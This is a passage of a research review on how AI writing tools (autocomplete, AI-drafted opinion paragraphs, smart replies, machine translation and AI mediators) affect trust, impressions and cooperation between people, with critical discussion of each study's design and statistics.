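Purcell and colleagues tested a lighter kind of help, in which people wrote their own messages with autocomplete from an adapted GPT-3.5. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the model suggested a continuation, and the writer could press Tab to accept it or type over it.

The two experiments had 1,637 American participants. In the first, 94 B players each wrote a message and 602 A players each read one. A players learned that B could use an AI tool, could not use one, or might have used one. These groups did not differ clearly in the points they sent (*p* = 0.068) or in how much they said they trusted B (*p* = 0.68). A non-significant result can just mean too few participants, so Purcell and colleagues also compared a model in which the groups did not differ with one in which they did. The trust ratings were 37 times more likely under the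 no-difference model, which is strong evidence of no effect. The points sent were only 4 times more likely under it, which is modest evidence.

In the second experiment, 493 A players each read eight messages, four of them by people who had the tool. Messages written without AI earned slightly more points (*p* = 0.023), a difference that accounted for about 1% of the variation. Telling A about the tool made no difference, and neither did telling B in advance that A would know. Labelling experiments have found much larger penalties, but here money was at stake and the label was milder, since A was told that B could use a tool, not that a machine had written the message. People also don't expect a heartfelt message from a stranger asking for points.

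The clear benefit of the AI tool was saving time. Purcell and colleagues divided the points each B player received by the time spent writing, and players with the tool earned far more points per minute. In the first experiment, this advantage was clear only when A did not know whether B had used AI, but in the second it was large whether or not A knew.

A ratio of this kind rises whenever writing gets faster, even if trust falls a little. Suppose a B player without the tool earns 6 points for a message that takes two minutes, and one with the tool earns 5.8 points for a message that takes one minute. The score almost doubles, from 3 to 5.8 points per minute, although the faster writer received less trust. The time saved may well be worth it to someone who writes fifty messages a day, but it doesn't benefit the people who read them.

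A program that counts categories of words showed that the AI-assisted messages were also longer and warmer in tone, with more long words and more of the confident language that the program's makers call clout. They scored slightly lower on authenticity, which the program infers from word choice, and contained fewer number words. B players in a trust game use numbers to make definite offers, such as returning half, so the tool may have led writers to offer friendly encouragement rather than terms they could be held to.

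Writers who took more of their words from the tool earned slightly fewer points in both experiments. This pattern is weak, and it may reflect the writers more than the text, since someone who cared little about the game might have accepted every suggestion.

### Opinions drafted by AI

Promises and appeals for money are a narrow kind of writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how people come across when they use AI to explain their opinions. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs. Participants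 had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then say which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were tiny. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they were not choosing the AI's version to save work. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

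A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated 10,008 paragraphs on 29 dimensions, with no mention of AI. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the difference between readers' impressions of a person's own paragraph and of the same person's AI-assisted paragraph. They excluded the 16% of cases where writers preferred their own text, since people are unlikely to send a version they like less.

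All 29 dimensions shifted. On scales from 0 to 100, AI made paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. It made their writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and a little less angry. The largest shifts in the writers' perceived background were in education, income and native language. The odds that a reader would put the writer in a higher education bracket rose more than fivefold, and the odds for a higher income bracket and for being a native English speaker each rose about fourfold.

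Writers whose own paragraph made them seem unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained only 2.6, so writers seemed more alike. The average distortion was almost the same for all three AI models, between 8.6 and 8.8 points. It varied more with the amount of text the model started from. It was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to improve a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite one.

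### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Writers welcomed some of these changes and objected to others. On a scale where 50 is neutral, they rated the idea of AI making their writing clearer at 81 and making their politics seem more extreme at 35. Yet they kept accepting paragraphs that made their politics seem more extreme. To test whether this was because they were unaware of the changes, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. Some warnings mentioned the unwelcome changes, some the welcome ones and some both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or how often they preferred it.

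The next attempt, with 769 more writers and 2,543 readers, was a 113-word instruction telling the AI not to distort the writer's position. The exaggeration of political extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2. This drop could be chance (*p* = 0.08), and even if it were real, most of the distortion would remain.

Reranking worked better. The AI writes several drafts, and the writer sees the one predicted to distort their position least. Because nobody can survey readers each time someone asks for help, Röttger and colleagues trained two reward models (models that predict people's ratings) on the ratings from the main study. One predicts how strongly readers will think a finished paragraph supports a proposition, from 0 to 100. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict how strongly readers would have thought the writer's own paragraph supported the proposition. Both were versions of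 GPT-4.1.

If the predicted score of a draft is *s* and the predicted score of the writer's own paragraph is *h*, the draft looks more extreme than the writer by

*δ* = |*s* − 50| − |*h* − 50|

A draft's penalty depends on *δ*, the number of points by which it is more extreme than the bullet points predict. The penalty is 0.688 × |*δ*| if *δ* is positive and 0.448 × |*δ*| if it is not. These weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate, respectively. Suppose the bullet points predict a score of 70, where 50 is neutral. A draft at 82 is 12 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 8.3. A draft at 64 is 6 points too moderate and gets 2.7. A draft at 73 gets 2.1, the lowest of the three, so the writer sees that one. In the experiment, the AI wrote ten drafts each time.

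On examples held back from training, the reward models' predictions missed by an average of 6 points for paragraphs and 9 for bullet points, about as much as the distortion they were meant to remove. Picking the best of ten drafts still cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

With reranking, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59% without it. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear, so drafts that toned down the politics also made writers seem less confident and clear. The boosts to apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and the boost to apparent knowledge by 17%. A company that trained its assistant this way would therefore need a reason other than user preference.

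### Trusting the author of an opinion

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether any of this affects what readers do with their money. In June 2026, 802 new readers played four rounds of a trust game, each with the writer of a different paragraph from the main study. They had 20 pence per round to keep or send, and were told that the usual trust-game rules applied. Two of the four paragraphs were AI-assisted.

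Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs were AI-assisted, almost 8% of the stake. The gain depended on how far the AI had distorted the impression the writer made. Röttger and colleagues had picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest average distortion and the 200 with the smallest. AI assistance added 0.58 pence when the distortion was small and 2.49 pence when it was large. In a parallel study with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions further than the writers' own paragraphs did, but only when the distortion was large.

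Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion and not from AI help itself. Their comparison of high- and low-distortion pairs is weaker than it looks, because the study did not randomly assign writers to the two groups. AI changes impressions most when the writer's own paragraph is poor, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many weak originals. If so, the 2.49 pence effect comes largely from replacing a bad paragraph with a competent one, and a person who already writes well should expect something closer to 0.58 pence.

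### Why the results differ

| | Bogliacino and colleagues | Purcell and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers knew about AI | B could send AI promises, but not whether B did | In some groups, whether B had a tool | Nothing |
| What senders wrote | A message asking for trust | A message asking for trust | A political opinion |
| What the AI did | Supplied five complete promises | Suggested continuations | Wrote the whole paragraph from bullet points |
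| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o |
| Readers who risked money | 541 | 1,095 | 802 |
| Effect of AI on trust | 5 points lower, within chance | None clear, then a slight loss | 1.56p higher out of 20p |

The most obvious difference between the experiments is what readers knew, but that does not fully explain the results. Trust rose only in the experiment that did not tell readers about AI, and people seldom suspect AI unless someone mentions it. However, the A players in Purcell and colleagues' experiments did not trust B less when they learned that B had a tool.

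Not telling readers about the AI doesn't guarantee a gain in trust either. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six real posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma 3, refine them in four ways. The 214 participants, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the altered posts and the originals about equally trustworthy. When asked afterwards which posts a human had written without AI, they were right 49% of the time. The study measured ratings, not decisions about money, but participants read the posts under the same kind of blind conditions that produced a large AI advantage for political paragraphs.

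The writing task explains more. People had chosen to publish the LinkedIn posts under their own names, so the posts were probably decent already and a model had little to improve. A two-line promise also leaves little to improve. There is much more to improve when a member of the public has to write 100 words on a randomly chosen political proposition. The paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' trust game came from bullet points, the kind of input that produced some of the largest distortions.

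The motive behind the text probably matters as well. An A player who reads "you have my word" knows that B makes money by sounding sincere, so A has a reason to discount polished writing. Someone who wrote a paragraph on immigration wasn't asking the reader for anything. If the paragraph makes its writer seem educated and confident, a reader may carry that impression into the trust game without questioning where it came from. This remains a guess, because none of the three teams varied both the kind of text and what readers knew about it.

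Sample size doesn't explain the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues had every reader judge both kinds of paragraph, which makes small effects easier to detect, but the larger of Purcell and colleagues' experiments also did this and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points, but its interval extends only to a 5-point gain. An advantage over human messages as large as 8 points is therefore unlikely, insofar as a yes-or-no choice can be compared with a share of 20 pence.

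The AI model's effect on the results is harder to judge. Completions from GPT-3.5 were much weaker help than a full paragraph from a 2025 model, and the three newer models behaved almost identically. Researchers would have to rerun each of these studies with current models before its figures could describe the tools people use now.

### Whether the extra trust was deserved

In Bogliacino and colleagues' game, choosing OUT paid a certain £1.25, while choosing IN paid an average of £2.50 multiplied by the share of B players who rolled. IN was therefore worth £1.15 without messages, £1.65 with human messages and £1.90 with AI promises available. A players had good reason to trust when AI was available, but 49% chose OUT and gave up about 65 pence each on average. Choosing OUT with a silent partner was also a mistake on average, because 21 of the 32 silent players rolled, which made IN worth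 about £1.64.

Partners were more cooperative on average when AI promises were available, but A players found it harder to tell which ones would roll. With human messages, 79% of those who promised went on to roll, against 49% of those who didn't and 37% of those who advised A to choose OUT. With AI promises available, 78% of promisers and 64% of the rest rolled, and almost none advised A to choose OUT.

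Purcell and colleagues collected data that could answer the same question for predictive text. Before the game, every B player stated how much they would return for each amount they might receive, from 0 to 30 points. The paper reports how much A players trusted B players, but not whether B players who wrote with the tool returned more or less than the others. The data are public, so someone could check.

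In Röttger and colleagues' game, the writers made no decisions, so they could neither honour nor betray a reader's trust. The experimenters paid every reader 1.5 times the amount they had sent, regardless of who had written the paragraph. The AI-assisted and human paragraphs came from the same people, so readers who sent more after an AI-assisted paragraph were not dealing with more honest partners. They could still have been correcting a mistake if clumsy writing had made honest people look unreliable. The researchers did not measure honesty, but on traits they could check, such as confidence, AI made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with writers' own reports.

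Joos and colleagues found a clearer example of unearned credit when one of their four prompts asked the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated those posts as more trustworthy and more transparent, although the idea wasn't the author's and nobody had checked it.

*Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a Princeton thesis (Dempsey, 2026), tests the whole exchange, in which two people write to each other and then play. In some games a language model edited the players' messages for tone and clarity, and in others it summarised them and pointed out ways both could gain. Editing lowered payoffs in trust games, most of all in prisoner's dilemmas with a strong temptation to defect. Summaries had no overall effect. Payoffs alone aren't enough to tell whether editing made players trust each other less or cheat more. In an exploratory analysis, both kinds of help raised payoffs when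 messages were in poor English. This fits Röttger and colleagues' data, in which AI did most for the people whose own writing served them worst.

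## Live conversations with suggested replies or machine translation

In the trust games described so far, one person usually wrote and a stranger read. In a live conversation the stranger writes back, so an AI suggestion that one person sends can change what the other writes next. This makes the experiments more like everyday messaging. As with Purcell and colleagues' autocomplete, participants decide how much to use the tool, which complicates the analysis.

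### Smart replies between strangers

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, recruited 219 pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree by text chat on the three best ways for Mechanical Turk to handle unfairly rejected work. A Google model supplied smart replies, which are short answers that a user can send with one tap. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether the app would offer smart replies, so both people in a pair, only one, or neither could have them. Participants did not know whether their partner had smart replies, or whether their partner had typed or tapped a given message.

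Conversations lasted about seven minutes and contained 21 messages on average, and 14.3% of messages were smart replies. People with access to smart replies sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Afterwards, participants rated how cooperative their partner's communication had been, and how warm (affiliation) and how dominant the partner seemed. They also read a definition of smart replies and guessed how often their partner had used them, from "never" to "always".

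| What differed | Partner seemed cooperative | Partner seemed warm | Partner seemed dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sent more smart replies | More (*p* = 0.018) | More (*p* = 0.007) | No clear change (*p* = 0.90) |
| Participant believed that partner sent more | Less (*p* < 0.0001) | Less (*p* < 0.0001) | More (*p* = 0.026) |
| Participant had smart replies to use | No clear change (*p* = 0.66) | No clear change (*p* = 0.72) | Less (*p* = 0.02) |

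People came across better when they used smart replies but worse when their partner thought they did. Both can be true because participants were poor at guessing whether their partner was using them. Guessed and actual use had a correlation of 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the guesses.

### Having the tool and using it

The results for actual use depend on a statistical method because the study randomly assigned only whether people had smart replies, not how many they used. Comparing partners who tapped many smart replies with partners who tapped few would be unreliable. People who tap "Sounds good" may already be agreeable, or they may be bored, and either could affect their ratings regardless of the tool.

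An intent-to-treat estimate compares those two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners with smart replies average a cooperation score of 34 and partners without them average 32. The intent-to-treat effect is 2 points, which is the effect of offering smart replies, because the average of 34 includes people who had the tool and ignored it.

To get from there to the effect of using them, researchers need to know how much the offer changed use. Suppose that partners with the tool tapped 20% of their messages, while partners without it could tap none. If tapped messages produced the whole gain, then 20% of tapped messages were worth 2 points, and 100% would be worth 2 / 0.20 = 10 points. This is an instrumental-variable estimate. In general,

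*b* = (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / (*D*₁ − *D*₀)

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the average ratings of partners with and without the tool, and *D*₁ and *D*₀ are the shares of their messages that they tapped. The random offer is the "instrument", because researchers use it to move people's behaviour without letting people choose their group. The bottom of the fraction is called the first stage.

Dividing by the first stage turns the 2 points into 10 but doesn't strengthen the evidence of an effect, because chance could produce the 10 as easily as the 2. The division is also valid only if the offer affected ratings solely through tapped messages, a condition known as the exclusion restriction.

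### The size of the gain

For cooperation, Hohenstein and colleagues estimated *b* = 15.66, the predicted difference between a partner who types every message and one who sends only smart replies. Few people in their data came close to sending only smart replies. They had removed six pairs in which smart replies made up over 75% of the messages.

The cooperation score comes from seven statements, each answered from 1 to 7. A coefficient of 15.66 makes sense only if the score is the sum of the answers, which ranges from 7 to 49. At the average level of use, 14.3%, the gain is 15.66 × 0.143, or about 2.2 points. This is a modest improvement of about a third of a point per statement. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.1 points, so the true effect could be very small. If the 14.3% average includes the half of participants who had no smart replies, then people with the tool used it about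 twice that much, and the gain from having it is nearer 4.5 points.

The offer of smart replies could have affected ratings in ways other than through tapped messages. Reading the suggestions may have changed what people typed. Hohenstein and colleagues argue against this because having smart replies made people's messages clearly more positive only when the analysis included tapped ones. But the estimate for typed messages alone was 0.019, nearly three-quarters of the 0.026 estimate for all messages. Although the estimate for typed messages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), this does not show that they stayed the same. Having smart replies also made people see their partner as less dominant, which may have led them to write more warmly. The partner would notice that warmth even without receiving any tapped messages.

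If such routes produced just 1 of the 2.2 points, the coefficient for tapped messages would fall from 15.66 to about 8.7. The intent-to-treat effect would not change, because it includes every route by which the offer has an effect. It is also the more useful number for a company deciding whether to add the feature to its app.

Tapping a smart reply is faster than typing, and a partner who answers quickly may seem more engaged. This would still be an effect of using smart replies, so it doesn't break the exclusion restriction, but part of the gain would come from speed rather than wording.

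Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 2.2 points. Of the 424 participants who remained after exclusions, 63 did not finish the survey. Even if all 63 had been talking to partners with smart replies, they would have had to rate those partners about 7.5 points lower than other people did to cancel the gain. The six pairs deleted for exceeding 75% smart replies are a greater concern. A pair can exceed that limit only if someone in it has the tool, so the deletions came only from conversations with smart replies, and probably from the worst of them. If those 12 people would have rated their partners 10 points below average, including them would reduce the gain by about 0.6 points.

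### Suspecting a partner

The penalty for suspected use has a much smaller *p*-value than the gain from actual use, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect because suspicions weren't randomly assigned. A frustrating chat may have led participants to suspect that their partner was using smart replies, in which case the bad impression caused the suspicion. Hohenstein and colleagues controlled for how many smart replies the partner had sent, but this doesn't remove the problem, since a partner can be curt or evasive while typing every word. They describe the result as correlational.

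Participants also guessed about AI use only after being asked. Zhu and Molnar's readers, who were told nothing about AI, judged the sender as if there were no chance of it, so in an ordinary chat many people would never form the suspicion that the survey measured. Labelling experiments, which randomly assign the belief that AI was used, show that it can cause this kind of penalty, at least for personal messages between imagined acquaintances.

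The estimated gain of 2.2 points from actual use is the net effect. If tapped messages made some partners suspicious and this lowered their ratings, the estimate already includes that loss.

Having the tool made no clear difference to how cooperative or warm people found the other person. But opposite reactions can average out to near zero, and some users do report them. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a tool that lets people answer an email by responding to questions about it. One user chose from the options and "barely thought about the counterpart", while another felt closer to the recipient because the AI's wording would leave a better impression.

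### Setting the tone

Google's smart replies tended to be cheerful. In a second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues also tested negative suggestions. They assigned 291 new pairs to chat with Google's smart replies, positive suggestions such as "I can't agree more", negative suggestions such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. Both people in a pair were in the same condition. A program scored the emotional tone of each message from −1 to 1.

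Conversations with negative smart replies were more negative than those with positive ones (*p* = 0.007) or Google's (*p* = 0.018), by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. Google's replies and the positive set produced much the same tone, but conversations with Google's replies were not clearly more positive than those with no smart replies. When the researchers scored only the messages people had typed themselves, the four groups hardly differed, so the tool changed the tone mainly by adding its own sentences to the conversations.

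In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves, even with their own tapped replies excluded (*p* = 0.031). So it isn't clear whether the positive tone of smart replies carries over to the messages people write. Hohenstein and colleagues also didn't report how the pairs in the second experiment rated each other, so we can only guess how negative suggestions affect the relationship.

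These systems are now outdated. Google's model offered stock phrases, which people used for about one message in seven. In the 2025 group chats described below, participants used suggestions from GPT-4o, a large language model, for well over a third of their messages.

### Who gets the blame

People can also blame a suggestion tool when a conversation goes badly. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), students chatted with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script, either agreeing with the student's choices or objecting until time ran out. Half the students used WhatsApp, and the other half used Allo, a now-discontinued Google messaging app with smart replies. The partner never sent a smart reply, so any AI involvement was on the student's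 side.

Students then divided responsibility for the outcome, as percentages adding up to 100, and rated how much they trusted their partner. Hohenstein and Jung removed conversations in which the partner's language was unusual, which left 98 to analyse, about 25 in each group.

| | Agreement, WhatsApp | Agreement, Allo | No agreement, WhatsApp | No agreement, Allo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: student | 52% | 48% | 17% | 20% |
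| Responsibility: partner | 48% | 47% | 84% | 64% |
| Responsibility: AI | not an option | 4% | not an option | 16% |
| Trust in partner | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

When the pair failed to agree, students using Allo assigned the AI 16% of the responsibility, all of it taken from the partner's share. The 16% is what remains after subtracting the student's and partner's average shares from 100%. A few students blamed the AI heavily, and Hohenstein and Jung's trimmed average, which discards extreme answers, is 7.5%. A moral crumple zone originally meant a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Here, the software took blame that would otherwise have gone to a person.

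Part of this shift may come from the questionnaire, because only Allo users could assign responsibility to "AI". WhatsApp users who thought the medium had got in the way could only assign that responsibility to their partner or themselves. People also tend to give some percentage points to a third option simply because it is offered.

The trust ratings don't have this flaw, and they were about a point higher with Allo, whether or not the pair agreed. But the two groups used apps that differed in more than smart replies. The 2023 experiment is a better test of the effect of smart replies, because everyone used the same app and only the smart replies differed. Among 361 people rating their partners, it found no clear change in perceived cooperation or warmth when the rater had smart replies. So the rise in trust may have come from other features of Allo, or from the students' knowledge that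 AI was involved, rather than from the suggestions. No similar experiment has tested the blame result, though it fits the idea that AI assistance acts as a social buffer, which Khadpe and colleagues proposed after their labelling experiments.

### Believing that a partner uses a translator

Blame matters even more in translation, where errors are common and it is often unclear who made them. An odd English sentence from a Chinese colleague may be the colleague's own English or a program's poor translation of good Chinese. To separate these possibilities, *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2014) varied both whether messages were machine-translated and whether people believed they were. The study paired 32 English speakers with 32 native Mandarin speakers who also knew English. One person in each pair had a map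 with a route on it and guided the other along it by text chat.

In half the pairs, the Mandarin speakers typed in English. In the other half, they typed in Chinese and Google Translate translated their messages. Regardless of which method the partner used, the researchers told half the English speakers that their partner was using machine translation and the other half that their partner was writing in English. Half the English speakers were therefore misinformed, and all of them believed what they were told.

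| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Typed English, believed typed | Typed English, believed translated | Translated, believed typed | Translated, believed translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's messages were clear | 4.54 | 5.69 | 5.01 | 4.45 |
| Quality of collaboration | 3.86 | 5.06 | 4.60 | 3.86 |
| Willing to work together again | 3.27 | 4.97 | 4.00 | 4.02 |

Participants who believed their partner's messages were machine-translated blamed the partner less for misunderstandings and had a better impression of the partner as a person (5.21 against 4.42), whether or not the messages were actually translated. The other benefits appeared only when the partner was typing in English. Gao and colleagues suspect that these participants expected clumsy machine output and were pleasantly surprised by a person's second-language English. When the messages were machine translations, they matched what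 participants expected, and participants blamed the text.

This randomised belief about machine translation had the opposite effect to the one that smart replies seemed to have. Recipients can blame the translator for awkward sentences that they would otherwise hold against the sender, whereas a smart reply suggests that the sender couldn't be bothered to type. Recipients' inferences therefore depend on why they think the sender used AI.

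The most favourable condition, though, required deception. The comparison most relevant to an honest system is between the two groups with true beliefs. People who wrote their own English and people who openly used a translator scored almost the same on clarity and exactly the same on collaboration. Willingness to work together again was higher with the translator (4.02 against 3.27), but Gao and colleagues did not test that difference, and each group had only eight people. They discuss designs that would exaggerate the translator's part in a conversation, but note that these would most benefit people who write in English themselves, possibly at the expense of those who depend on the translator.

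### Mistranslations that read well

In 2014, Google Translate made obvious errors. Later systems write fluently even when they are wrong, so people lose a clue that the machine is to blame. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) observed 19 pairs who role-played conversations between a landlord and a tenant, a client and a cleaner, or a parent and a prospective nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and both knew that a machine, the mid-2021 version of Google Translate, was translating their messages. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the original messages beside the translations.

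Of the 628 turns in the 19 conversations, 236 (38%) caused some miscommunication or needed correction by a participant. Ten of the pairs completed their task. When people noticed that something was wrong, they ignored the confusing part in 60 turns, guessed its meaning in 21 and asked for clarification in 20. The other person then took a vague but plausible answer to mean that the message had got through.

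The worst errors were those that nobody noticed. A parent told a prospective nanny that one child had a cashew allergy, and asked whether he had experience with allergies and training with an epi pen. The man playing the nanny, an Igbo speaker, took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn and answered that he could handle them. The parent took this as reassurance about the allergy. In the interview afterwards, the man said he had understood everything, but changed his mind when he saw the transcript.

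Other errors changed what people thought of each other. An Igbo speaker playing a tenant politely asked when the landlord could send someone to fix the ceiling. The translation began "Please hurry up", and the participant playing the landlord was surprised that a tenant would write like that. He had readily blamed the translator earlier, when it left Igbo words untranslated, but he took this fluent error to be the tenant's own tone. Other participants received messages that seemed rude, blaming or even flirtatious, and were not sure whether the person or the program was responsible.

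Simplifying a message to help the machine translator could do similar damage. One participant, playing a client, repeated a request in simpler and simpler words until "can you please clean the building for me" became "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow." The cleaner would have read a direct order from someone who does not usually speak that way.

Robertson and Díaz studied 19 conversations with no comparison group, so they can show that such things happen but not how often they would in real life, where a parent would probably check more carefully about an allergy. Their findings do qualify those of Gao and colleagues. Knowing that a translator is involved protects the partner's reputation only as long as the recipient can recognise the translator's errors. Better translation produces fewer errors, but those that remain look more like something a person meant to say. Studies with translators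 from 2014 and 2021 can't settle whether the fall in errors outweighs this effect.

Robertson and Díaz recommend making the translator more visible in the conversation. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (2026) tested one way to do so in an experiment with 32 participants. They compared a family conversation without language support, one in which a system called GenSync showed only its interpretation of each message, and one in which GenSync also showed the original. They rated the quality of the conversation at 3.00 out of 5 without support, 2.62 with the interpretation alone and 3.53 with both, which was clearly better than either alternative. The drop from 3.00 to 2.62 could be due to chance, although the paper's heading for this result includes the claim that interpretation without the original can make conversations worse.

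### Rephrasing and mediation in disagreements

Smart replies and translators are meant to convey what people want to say, while other systems try to improve the relationship between people who disagree. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model gave people in political discussions rewordings of their messages that restated the other side's view, acknowledged it or were more polite. According to this summary, their conversation partners rated the conversations as better and showed more democratic reciprocity (respect for people with opposing views), but participants' positions on policy did not shift systematically.

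*Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025) also measured behaviour, using a cooperation game. The study paired 482 people with partners who did or didn't share their views, and a language model suggested messages as they talked. Some participants got "personalized" suggestions, which matched their own views and style. Others got "relational" suggestions, whose style depended on whether the partner shared their views. People normally cooperate less with those who hold opposing views. Personalized suggestions widened this gap, while relational ones raised cooperation between people who disagreed to the level found between people who agreed.

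The same model produced both results, so the difference came from what the designers asked it to do. A tool that serves only the sender can make the sender a worse partner, which a test of user satisfaction would miss. Similarly, in Dempsey's games, a model that edited messages for tone and clarity lowered players' combined earnings, so better-worded messages evidently don't always help people agree.

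An AI mediator goes further by writing for a whole group at once. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI trained to collect a group's opinions on a social or political question and draft a statement that the whole group might accept. Members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many then moved closer to a shared view. According to Huq and colleagues, people who read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge in the same way.

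*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses the system under the name Habermas Machine and notes that there had been little empirical work on whether language models are good at such tasks. The experiment fills that gap for the quality of the statements but provides less evidence about relations within the group. Participants can endorse a well-written compromise without trusting the others who signed it, and they can agree with a machine's account of their common ground without having negotiated anything with each other. Mediation also removes the attribution problem of other intermediaries, since nobody mistakes the group statement for one member's own words.

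### Groups on a simulated social network

Conversations on social media involve more people, and each person sees comments that others wrote with AI's help. Møller, Romero and colleagues built a Reddit-like discussion platform for *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) and put 680 Americans on it in groups of five. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, every member had one of four GPT-4o tools: a chatbot beside the thread, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on draft comments, or three ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

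All four tools made comments longer, with the chatbot raising the average from 19 words to 29. None clearly improved the discussion for readers, and "dislike" reactions increased with every tool. Participants in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups found the comments less informative and of lower quality than participants without AI did. People also rated the replies to their own comments lower with every tool except the ready-made replies, where ratings were slightly higher, though the evidence for that increase is weak.

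Ready-made replies, the exception here, are the tool most like the smart replies that Hohenstein and colleagues studied. Messages in the groups that had them also drew more "love" reactions. Participants who used ready-made replies chose the agreeing option 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%, so these groups probably received more agreement. Short, agreeable suggestions seem to make people like each other's messages a little more, whereas tools that help people write at greater length make messages worse to read.

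Participants also often suspected each other of using AI. In groups without AI, they thought that 14% of the others had used it, although the rules forbade outside tools. In groups with AI, they thought that between 38% and 44% had. Of the participants with the chatbot, 94% used it at least once, but only about one comment in seven directly overlapped with its text, since many people used it to check facts or explore the topic. Participants in these groups therefore greatly underestimated how many others had consulted the chatbot, though they may have overestimated how many had used its words.

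Møller and colleagues conclude that AI lowered the quality of later conversation even among people who did not use it, but their design is poorly suited to proving such a spillover. Every member of an AI group had the tool, so those who didn't use it had chosen not to, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affect ratings. To isolate a spillover, researchers would have to randomly withhold the tool from some members of a group. The five people in a group also read the same comments, so their ratings are not independent. The article describes tests that compare individual participants, but the researchers randomly assigned only about 27 groups to each condition, and some of the weaker differences may disappear in an analysis by group.

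### Who stays in the room

People can also leave an online conversation, and Huq and colleagues measured this in July and August 2025, in chats between Americans about controversial political topics. Each session had 6 to 15 people in rooms of three or four. In each of four rounds, they talked for three minutes, then stayed, moved to another room or started a new one. Some sessions had no AI. In the others, GPT-4o offered each person a new suggestion after every message in the room. The "individual" version was given only the user's stance and instructed to reinforce it, even if it was divisive. The "relational" version was also given the stances of the others in the room and instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

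The outcome was stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a room. If two supporters and two opponents of a policy are split into rooms of two, the correlation is 1 when the supporters share one room and the opponents share the other, and −1 when each supporter is with an opponent. Random mixing in a large population gives a value near zero.

With relational suggestions, assortativity fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, while without AI it stayed level or rose slightly. The difference in trend was 0.056 per round (95% interval 0.017 to 0.095). Individual suggestions did not change assortativity relative to no AI, but the rooms' average opinions moved further apart. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the mixing came from people's choice of rooms. Room choice is a measure of behaviour, although a three-minute chat with strangers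 requires little commitment.

About a quarter of the people with relational suggestions never used one, and three-quarters used them for fewer than half of their messages. The suggestions still made up 37% of all messages, because the people who used them most also wrote more. Everyone in the room read those messages, and the messages participants typed themselves became more positive too. This change in typed messages agrees with the first of Hohenstein and colleagues' experiments but not the second, so a warm tone may spread when the suggestions respond to the conversation but not when they are stock phrases.

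Huq and colleagues propose that friendlier talk made it easier to stay with people who disagreed. The suggestions caused friendlier talk, since participants received them at random. But the link between friendlier talk and more mixing is only a correlation, and the *p*-value for the key relationship is 0.043. People may have stayed for other reasons, such as having more to read.

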